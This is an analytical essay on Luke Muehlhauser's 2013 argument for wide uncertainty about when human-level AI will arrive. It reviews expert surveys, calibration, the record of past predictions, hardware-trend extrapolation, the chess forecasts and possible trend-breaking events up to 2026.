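# Luke Muehlhauser's "When Will AI Be Created?" (2013) and the case for wide uncertainty about AI timelines

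## What the essay claims and what its uncertainty commits one to

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most debated level is human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly what humans can do intellectually. Researchers have offered dates for it since the 1950s, and informed people have differed by centuries. In May 2013, Luke Muehlhauser addressed the question in *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He declined to pick a date because he thought the evidence was too poor for anyone to be confident of either an early arrival or a very late one.

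MIRI is a small non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Muehlhauser was its executive director. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines website, the institute changed its name and turned towards research while he was in charge. In 2013 it cut back on public outreach to focus on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. That work could probably wait if human-level AI were 500 years away, so the case for funding it now depends partly on when such AI is likely to arrive.

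Several recent articles prompted the essay. Kevin Drum at *Mother Jones* had just forecast that AIs would be as smart as humans by 2040, and it seemed to Muehlhauser that Karl Smith at *Forbes* and "M.S." at *The Economist* roughly agreed. Drum reached that date by extrapolating computer hardware, according to *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

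### Why the date mattered

Other people thought human-level AI was far too distant to plan for. Muehlhauser referred to a 2009 video dialogue in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, expected AI within one to ten decades, while Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thought a few thousand years more reasonable. MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced a transcript of the dialogue two weeks after the essay.

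A month after the essay, Muehlhauser learned that this gap in timelines largely explained why Aaronson disagreed with him about what to do. Aaronson had objected that people know too little about AI to act on the worry that it might be unfriendly. In emails with the researcher Jonah Sinick, published as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013), Muehlhauser reports asking Aaronson whether the objection would still hold if he accepted roughly the essay's distribution of dates. Aaronson said no. If he put any significant weight on AI within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks "would almost certainly be different".

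Muehlhauser recognized that a harder objection remained. Even if AI was fairly likely in the second half of the century, perhaps nobody in 2013 could know what to do about it. Sinick looked for people who had foreseen something decades ahead and found the record discouraging. Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 calculated how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, had the chemistry right, but he was far off about how fast emissions would grow and expected the warming to benefit people. Sinick noted that if Arrhenius's contemporaries had burned more coal on his advice, they would have done harm. A timeline bears on whether to worry now, but it is much less useful for choosing a project that would help.

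### The claim and the argument for it

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident that human-level AI would come in the next 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. Anyone who was confident of either, he wrote, was "pretending to know too much". Counted from 2013, those limits are 2043 and 2113.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), notes for readers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, sets out Muehlhauser's argument. Surveys of AI experts are of little use, because optimists may be more likely to end up in the sample and research on expert judgement suggests that experts are bad at this kind of forecast. Extrapolating hardware progress probably fails too, since AI also needs software, which looks like the bottleneck. Software progress could in principle be extrapolated, but it is uneven and hard to measure well. Over several decades, events such as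 a societal collapse or a change in the incentives for building AI could also speed progress up or slow it down. Muehlhauser concluded that wide uncertainty was appropriate.

Muehlhauser's argument removes reasons for confidence, but it doesn't produce the specific limits of 30 and 100 years. A reader could accept every step and think the right limits were 10 and 500 years. Muehlhauser seems to have given a little weight to the evidence he distrusted. In a later report on AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote that surveys and hardware trends do point to AI arriving this century, "but only weakly". The limits are best read as a judgement about how much anyone can conclude from weak evidence.

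### What "confident" means for an event that happens once

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A confidence interval, as AI forecasters use the phrase, is a range of dates that the forecaster believes contains the true date with a stated probability. A forecaster's 70% intervals are about the right width if, over many questions, about 70% of them contain the true answer.

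Sinick, who read Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* for the correspondence with Muehlhauser, was struck by how well calibrated weather forecasters are, and noted that people predict better where they get quick feedback on their guesses. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive can't learn from such feedback, as weather forecasters do, because it arrives only once.

Suppose that in 2013 one forecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would arrive before 2043, another gave 30%, and AI then arrived in 2035. The outcome is consistent with both forecasts. It favours the first by 7 to 3, the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, but this is weak evidence. Only a long record of forecasts with known outcomes could show whether the first forecaster's 70% claims come true 70% of the time.

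Muehlhauser's claim was about how much confidence the evidence of 2013 could support. An early arrival of AI does not refute it, because he never denied that AI might come early. To refute it, a critic would have to show that people in 2013 had grounds for more confidence than he allowed.

### A worked example

If "confident" means a probability of 70% or more, Muehlhauser's claim requires any forecast to give less than 70% probability to AI arriving within 30 years, and less than 70% to it taking more than 100 years. The 70% threshold is only an illustration, and the result depends on it.

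Accepting these limits on confidence commits one to more than admitting ignorance. It means giving human-level AI more than a 30% chance of arriving by 2113 and more than a 30% chance of not arriving by 2043.

To see which forecasts pass, assume that the waiting time is exponential. This means that in every year in which AI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving in the next. The assumption is crude, but it has the advantage that a single number, the median wait *m*, fixes the whole curve. The probability of arrival within *t* years is

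1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

A forecast with a median of 15 years gives a 75% chance that AI arrives within 30 years, and it fails because it puts too much probability on an early date. A median of 50 years gives a 34% chance within 30 years and a 25% chance beyond 100, so that forecast passes comfortably. A median of 200 years gives a 71% chance beyond 100 years, and that forecast fails because it puts too much probability on a late date. A forecast passes if its median is between about 17 and about 194 years, which puts the median date between about 2030 and about 2207.

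A very wide range of forecasts meets this condition, and Drum's may be one of them. If he meant that AI was as likely as not by 2040, his median was 27 years, the curve gives a 54% chance of AI within 30 years, and he and Muehlhauser did not disagree. If he meant that AI was nearly certain by 2040, his forecast fails the condition. We can't tell which he meant from the date alone. Sinick's notes on Silver's book warn against this habit of giving a central estimate without an interval.

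The meaning of "confident" also affects which forecasts the claim rules out. A threshold of 90% allows medians from about 9 years to about 660, which excludes hardly anyone with a considered opinion, while a threshold of 50% allows only medians between 30 and 100 years. The claim can therefore sound bold or nearly empty depending on a number that readers may fill in for themselves.

Oddly, Muehlhauser's claim also allows narrow forecasts, which the exponential curve can't show because it always spreads its probability widely. Imagine a forecaster who is 95% sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2050 and 2100. This person gives at most 5% to the years before 2043 and at most 5% to the years after 2113, and so passes both tests while claiming to know far more than Muehlhauser thought anyone could. Read literally, the claim rules out only confidence that AI will arrive before 2043 and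 confidence that it will arrive after 2113. Any objection to this forecast has to come from the argument about surveys, software and disruptions. Muehlhauser plainly meant something wider than the literal claim requires, since his own 70% interval in 2015 ran from 10 to 120 years.

### "I don't know" as a probability distribution

Yudkowsky (2013) reached a similar view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He conceded that everyone at MIRI would love to know the date, but he did not see how they could get strong evidence about it. The date depends on many quantities, most of them poorly known, and he expected a formal model mainly to reproduce that uncertainty. His slogan was therefore "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!"

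He qualified the slogan in brackets, saying that even this kind of "I don't know" has to correspond to some probability distribution over decades, though not a tight one. People who plan for the future are acting on some such distribution, whether or not they have written it down. At the time, Yudkowsky was trying to work out why his median date for AI was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. A draft gave the medians as about 2035 and 2080, but Yudkowsky kept only the gap in the final version because he had come to think that arguing over exact dates was largely a distraction.

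Both men gave very broad intervals, and both pass the test above. On the exponential curve, a median of 2035 gives a 61% chance of AI within 30 years of 2013. A median of 2080 gives a 27% chance within 30 years and a 36% chance that it takes more than 100. Two people can therefore agree that nobody knows the decade, yet give probabilities of AI within a generation that differ by more than a factor of two. Yudkowsky thought the discrepancy "too large to ignore", and he was right. For someone deciding whether to start a research programme, the difference between 61% and 27% may well matter more than the shared uncertainty.

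Aaronson had also professed ignorance. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he recalled having said in the 2009 dialogue that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he was unsure even of the rough power of ten. If the probability is spread evenly over the powers of ten from 10 years to 10,000, about 16% falls within the first 30 years and a third within the first century. The remaining 67% lies beyond 100 years, just under the 70% bar. An exponential curve with a median of 3,000 years puts 98% beyond the first century and fails by a wide margin.

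If Aaronson had been truly uncertain about the exponent, he would have seen a sizeable chance of AI within a few decades, and he told Muehlhauser that such a chance would have changed his priorities. In setting his actual priorities, he had treated "it could be thousands of years" as if it meant "it will probably be centuries".

Aaronson later reached much the same diagnosis. He wrote that he should have taken more seriously the chance that AI might transform civilisation within a decade, and that his mistake was to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He concluded that one should never use radical ignorance as an excuse for guessing, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

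In his own defence, Aaronson also recalls that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Instead, researchers steadily enlarged neural networks, which neither man foresaw. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle by which he should have predicted this. That seems a fair excuse for missing the date, but a poor one for leaning towards the far end of the range, since someone with no way of predicting the date had no special reason to think it remote.

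### Advice for better forecasts, and the reception of the view

Muehlhauser did not think uncertainty was a reason to stop forecasting. Grace lists the methods he recommended:

- Give explicit numbers, so that others can check the forecast later.
- Name signposts in advance, meaning concrete events that would suggest AI is nearer or further off than expected.
- Aggregate the forecasts of many people, which by Sinick's reading of Silver beats the average individual by 15 to 20%.
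- Decompose the question into simpler ones and forecast those.

Signposts look the most useful of these for a one-time event, because forecasters can check them early and get some of the feedback they otherwise lack. Yudkowsky's worry applies directly to decomposition. Splitting one unknown into five makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it narrows the answer only if somebody has good data on some of the pieces.

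The essay's view became close to standard among the few people then working on AI risk. Staff at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, broadly accepted it. Their agreement is only limited evidence for the view, because the two groups were small and in close contact.

In *Superintelligence*, as quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom gave human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He started from surveys of AI researchers, whose median answers implied a 10% chance that machines would still be unable to do most human jobs in 2075. Bostrom thought 10% was too low, even for 2100, so he put more weight on later dates than the experts did. Muehlhauser, by contrast, had doubted that such surveys were of much use.

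## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

The obvious way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive is expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for dates or probabilities. Muehlhauser gave the answers little weight, partly because of selection bias, which can leave a sample with more optimists than is typical of the field. He also thought that experts are bad at this kind of forecast, in which case even a representative sample would be of little help.

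In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI used psychologists' findings about when expert judgement works to assess predictions of human-level AI. Experts do well when they repeat a task often, soon learn whether they were right and can break the problem into parts, and badly when they have only their own impressions to go on. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive had only one clearly favourable feature, which was that everyone expects some errors.

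Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished problems that need hard work from problems that need insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a job will take if they aren't doing it themselves, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major open problem. Forecasters who base their predictions only on effort and money first need to show that AI requires no new ideas, and many didn't.

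### The database of predictions and the error in it

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled a database for MIRI of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, which Armstrong and Sotala used to see what people had predicted. Of these statements, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance.

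The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most popular choice was 15 to 25 years ahead. By the paper's count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell between 16 and 25 years away. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Expert and non-expert predictions were so similar that the paper concluded expertise added nothing.

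That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. The comparison apparently relied on a column about how each person arrived at a date, in which 62 entries read "expert authority". That label seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons beyond their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between the authors about what the data meant.

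Armstrong's recount, which Grace included with the correction, groups predictors by occupation. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level AI, put 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. These percentages are consistent with counts of 7 in 13, 7 in 15, 6 in 22 and 1 in 8, so a few people's predictions could change them considerably. The cluster remains among AGI researchers and futurists but is faint among other AI researchers.

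AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contradicts the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. It is a cleaned version of the database, with duplicates and other doubtful entries removed, and contains 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for the rest. These differences don't make the experts reliable. They still disagree by decades, and if two experts give dates fifty years apart, at most one of them can be nearly right.

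### Michie's poll and the Müller–Bostrom survey

A database of published predictions overrepresents people who have something exciting to publish. A survey at least reaches some people who would not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts found that surveys gave median dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

The earliest known survey dates from 1972, and the AI researcher Donald Michie published it in 1973. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They chose among a few dates for when computers would reach adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) reports that 27% expected such computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

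The fifty years ended in 2022, and no such computer existed then. The first group was badly wrong, the middle group was also wrong, and the third was right. But if human-level AI arrives within the next few years, those in the middle group who had fifty years in mind will have been off by only a little for such a long forecast. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so we can't check their calibration. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer was fifty years, which is no more optimistic than the answers researchers gave four decades later.

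*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the best-known survey from the period when Muehlhauser was writing, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The table gives the median answers.

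| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The response rates support Muehlhauser's worry about samples. People at the AGI conferences had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers, and the overall 50% date of 2040 is the same as theirs. The most-cited authors are the better group to look at, and their 50% date was 2050, but 71 of the 100 did not answer and we don't know what they thought.

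Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Muehlhauser counted such disruptions among his reasons for uncertainty, so the survey left out something he thought a forecast should include.

### How much selection bias matters

Katja Grace thought Muehlhauser had dismissed surveys too quickly. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace argued that the selection bias was probably no more than a few decades, and that its direction was known and its size could be roughly estimated. If AI experts give a 10% chance of AI by some year, the true chance is probably no higher, so their estimate can still serve as an upper bound.

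AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and optimists about human-level AI are more likely to specialise in it. Comparing groups gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who expected it several decades sooner than people outside the field. The bias is probably no larger than these gaps. It may well be smaller, because AGI researchers' optimism could come from understanding the prospects better.

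Grace's argument seems right about selection bias. Moving the overall 50% date in the Müller–Bostrom survey twenty years later gives 2060, which still makes HLMI more likely than not this century. Selection bias justifies correcting the survey but not discarding it. The lack of feedback is a more serious problem, because no correction can supply knowledge the respondents never had.

### The argument from past failure

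In work for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser checked the common sceptical argument that AI researchers have been promising human-level AI for decades and have always been wrong. He tracked down the original predictions and found that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973 and that later writers have often exaggerated it.

Two of the most quoted predictions look different in context. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". But he added that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The same article claimed that a robot that could barely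 get down a straight corridor was fit to roam the moon for months, and it misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald".

Some experts did make optimistic predictions in the 1960s. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and in 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. After about 1973, though, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that captured specialists' knowledge of one narrow task. The search for published predictions found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

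The 65 predictions are also less varied than they look. Muehlhauser traced 46 of them, about 70%, to three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s (18) and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). MIRI's contractors found many of these through their own social networks, so researchers with other contacts might have found a rather different set.

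All this considerably weakens the argument from past failure. The documented failures come mostly from a few people in one period. AI Impacts counts only eleven other predictions in the database from before 1980, whereas 63 people answered the question in Michie's poll, and most of them did not expect human-level AI within twenty years. The record shows that leading scientists can be wrong by decades about their own field, which is all that Muehlhauser's case for uncertainty requires, but it doesn't support a rule that AI experts always predict too early.

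Their mistake may also have been foreseeable. Muehlhauser read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI and concluded that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to it at the time.

### Surveys since 2013

In 2013 there was little to check AI forecasts against. Since then, Grace and colleagues have surveyed machine learning researchers several times, asking about narrow milestones as well as HLMI, and the predicted dates for some of those milestones have passed. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's essay in Asterisk, checks the forecasts that 352 experts made in 2016. Six milestones arrived earlier than the experts' 50% dates and six later. The only outcome outside their 90% intervals was that AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. Well-calibrated forecasters would also be expected to miss about one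 in twelve.

The same researchers' dates for HLMI are much less stable. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, questioned some of the 2016 respondents again and found that their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

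The wording of the question matters even more. HLMI in that survey meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably do every job, yet when Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. That gap is much larger than the likely selection bias. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median respondent gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

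The newest large expert survey is the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from April and May 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, which is a broader group than the people who attend AGI conferences. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

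According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is only about 40% (80% times 50%), and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

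### The 2022 tournament and the direction of recent errors

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament in 2022 for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, mostly on political and economic questions over short periods. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and a median of 2046 for the experts, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Only nine of the experts who answered specialised in AI, though the median for those nine was also 2046.

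The forecasts were still incoherent after four months of discussion and prizes for good arguments. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median estimate was a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

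Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants clearly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. But the four AI results probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be.

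The 2026 panel may be making the same mistake. Its median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

People who expect very fast progress have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI advancing very quickly from 2025 to 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A separate group, whose median date for HLMI was 2030, did better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue.

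Recently, broad panels have expected AI progress to come later than it did, and the boldest forecasters have expected it earlier. This complicates Grace's reply to Muehlhauser. Selection bias is a reason to move experts' dates later, but doing so would have made the forecasts on the tournament's AI questions less accurate. Even if we know which way selection bias shifts forecasts, we may not know whether they are too early or too late overall.

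Forecasters have also been overconfident. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 2 of the answers fell within the forecasters' middle 50% range, where about 8 should have. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would do that badly about once in 500 tries. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers to write down forecasts because so many people he spoke to held very confident opinions about AI. In 2025 he found that the participants had been overconfident.

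Two of Muehlhauser's suggestions were to give explicit numbers and to combine many people's forecasts. Explicit numbers have been useful mainly because they expose mistakes. If the superforecasters had only called an Olympiad gold medal "unlikely", nobody could say how wrong they were. Combining forecasts improves accuracy. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on geopolitical questions, mostly about events less than a year away. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation.

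Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share. The 2.3% was the superforecasters' group figure, and pooling their views did not correct it. Across all the tournament questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the combined forecasts were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

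## Trend extrapolation and events that could break a trend

Trend extrapolation relies on a measured quantity instead of specialists' opinions, and it has a good record in technology forecasting. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) cites the most thorough check of old technology forecasts he had seen, a 2012 review by Mullins. Mullins found that quantitative trends usually gave more accurate forecasts than any other method, including expert judgement. Muehlhauser still gave very little weight to the falling price of computing, the trend that most AI forecasters extended.

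### The hardware method

About half of the timeline analyses that AI Impacts could find extrapolate hardware. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, sets out the usual steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Extend the falling price of computing into the future.
3. Find the year in which that much computation becomes cheap.
4. Guess how much longer the software will take, and add that.

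For the first step, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much computing it takes to match the basic image processing of the retina, then scaled up to the whole brain. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and arrived at roughly 100 trillion instructions per second. Grace points out that the retina may not be typical of the brain and may do more than the programs that imitate it, and that size may be a poor guide to computation. Muehlhauser had seen estimates that differed by many orders of magnitude.

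The third step depends on what counts as cheap. Grace estimates that the price of given hardware takes about fifteen years to fall from $1 million to $1,000, or about five years for each tenfold drop. At that rate, a forecaster who is wrong about the brain's computing power by a factor of 10,000 will be wrong by about twenty years about when hardware to match it becomes cheap.

The answers in Muehlhauser's review are correspondingly far apart.

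| Estimate | When computing power matches the brain at the chosen price |
|---|---|
| Moravec's method, as applied in 2015 | Already, at about $3 an hour |
| An estimate listed by AI Impacts | About 2019 |
| Moravec's own forecast from 2009 | 2029 to 2039, for $1,000 |
| Assumptions from a workshop on brain emulation | 2027, 2043 or 2055, to compete with a person earning $100 an hour |
| Another estimate listed by AI Impacts | 2042 to 2087 |

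Older forecasts of this kind have mostly failed. According to AI Impacts, I. J. Good predicted human-level AI for 1993, give or take a decade, partly based on the price of electronics and the number of neurons in the brain. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge expected it within thirty years, and in 1996 Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021. In 1988 David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and allowed perhaps another twenty years for the software, so his forecast could still come true.

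### The missing software trend

Muehlhauser used the honeybee to illustrate why hardware is not enough. Computers had probably matched a bee's brain in raw power for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors as a bee does. To him, every allowance for software he had seen in a hardware forecast looked like a guess.

Hardware and software can also partly replace each other. In the board game Go, for example, Grace reports that a strong program, MoGo, running 64 simulations played about as well as a weak one, FatMan, running 1,024. Human-level AI could therefore need much less hardware than a brain or much more, depending on whether engineers write better or worse software than evolution produced. The date of brain-equivalent hardware is a good guide to when human-level AI will arrive only if even large improvements in software save little hardware. Grace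 had seen only partial data on this, and only for chess and Go.

Few people had tried to extrapolate software progress, which Muehlhauser thought was too uneven and too hard to measure. Software progress was also hard to separate from hardware progress, since the deep learning advances of the time came from algorithms that happened to suit graphics chips.

Robin Hanson, an economist, asked AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their subfield had covered in the past twenty years. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, most said 10% or less and few saw any acceleration, which implied that reaching human level would take about two more centuries. The same community's survey answers implied a few decades. Without an agreed measure, no one could tell which answer reflected real progress.

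Some forecasters instead listed what AI still lacked and estimated the least time it would take to develop it. Muehlhauser admitted that this method was mostly gut feeling, but it was part of why he predicted in 2015, confidently and correctly, that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years.

Forecasters can also do without a trend. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), whose analysis AI Impacts lists, started from the sixty years researchers had already spent on AI. They used a Pareto distribution, under which a long wait so far is a reason to expect a long wait ahead, and got a median of about sixty more years. In the simplest version, the chance of arrival within *t* years is *t*/(*t* + 60). That gives a 33% chance that AI arrives within 30 years and a 38% chance that it takes more than 100, which would have made Muehlhauser's two limits quite reasonable. But the method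 ignores everything researchers have learned about AI. In 2026, seventy years after the field's founding conference, it gives a median of seventy more years, however fast AI is improving.

### The chess forecasts

Chess had a good measure of progress, which AI in general lacked. Both people and programs can have Elo ratings, which rise when they beat strong opponents and fall when they lose. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds very regular progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary improvement. It is hard to tell how much of that jump came from software, because the testers introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at the same time.

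In 1986 David Levy, an expert on computer chess, extrapolated from chess programs' ratings between 1967 and 1985 and projected that they would reach world champion level in 1994. Three years later, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the world computer chess championship in Edmonton predicted when a program would beat the human champion. Their mean answer was 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never", and the median was about 2000, according to the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley 1993). IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997.

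The trend's prediction was therefore three years too early, and the median expert prediction was three years too late. The trend did a little better than these equal errors suggest, because Levy drew it eleven years before the event and the experts answered eight years before. It was clearly more accurate than the mean expert prediction, which was eight years too late, but a few very late answers can raise a mean a lot.

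Chess gives Mullins's finding only weak support, because even this modest advantage depends on what counts as beating the champion. After the match, Levy (1997) concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's four best players, but not necessarily stronger than Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program with a higher rating than any human to 2006. By that standard, the trend was twelve years early, the median six years early and the mean almost exactly right. The comparison is rough because the programs earned their ratings mostly against each other, but it uses the same measure that Levy had extrapolated.

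The trend gave a much more accurate forecast than experts who reasoned from particular obstacles. Levy did not believe his own graph, and in 1989 he guessed 2014. Robert Hyatt, who wrote one of the leading programs, said 2000 in the survey but moved to 2010–2020 in early 1993. He had spent years on the problem of isolated passed pawns, which can win or lose a game, and no program could search far enough ahead to tell which. Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later. Even just before that match, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He scored two and a half. Reasoning from obstacles can still be useful, since Muehlhauser's ten-year prediction came from the same kind of reasoning and turned out well. But Hyatt's revised forecast was wrong even though he knew his obstacle far better than anyone knew the obstacles to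 human-level AI.

Chess also bears on the hardware method. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, calculated that Deep Blue had about 3% of the computing power he attributed to a human brain. He thought this supported his estimate, since Kasparov could plausibly apply 3% of his brainpower to chess. Grace drew nearly the opposite lesson, because someone using the hardware method would have expected champion-level chess only when computers matched the whole brain, and it came much sooner. Grace's reading seems better, because nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used, and Moravec could have explained a figure of 1% or 30% just as easily.

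### Events that could break a trend

Even a good trend can bend. The table lists the eight possible disruptions that Muehlhauser's essay named.

| Possible disruption | Likely effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An end to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip | Slower | Partly: the doubling has slowed, but specialised chips and higher spending have more than made up for it |
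| Exhaustion of the easy discoveries | Slower | No sign of it in the overall pace |
| Societal collapse | Slower | No |
| Unwillingness to proceed, for example over safety | Slower | Many calls for a halt, but no lasting one |
| Brain science that reveals how general intelligence works | Faster | No |
| Human enhancement that speeds up research | Faster | No |
| Quantum computing | Faster | Machines exist, but AI progress has not depended on them |
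| A tipping point in the incentives to develop AI | Faster | Yes |

Muehlhauser remarked in 2015 that the tipping point had arguably already been under way when he wrote about it. He cited the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argued that several applications had become good enough to sell, so that even small improvements were worth large sums, which attracted investment that led to more improvements. Russell thought industry had probably spent more on AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

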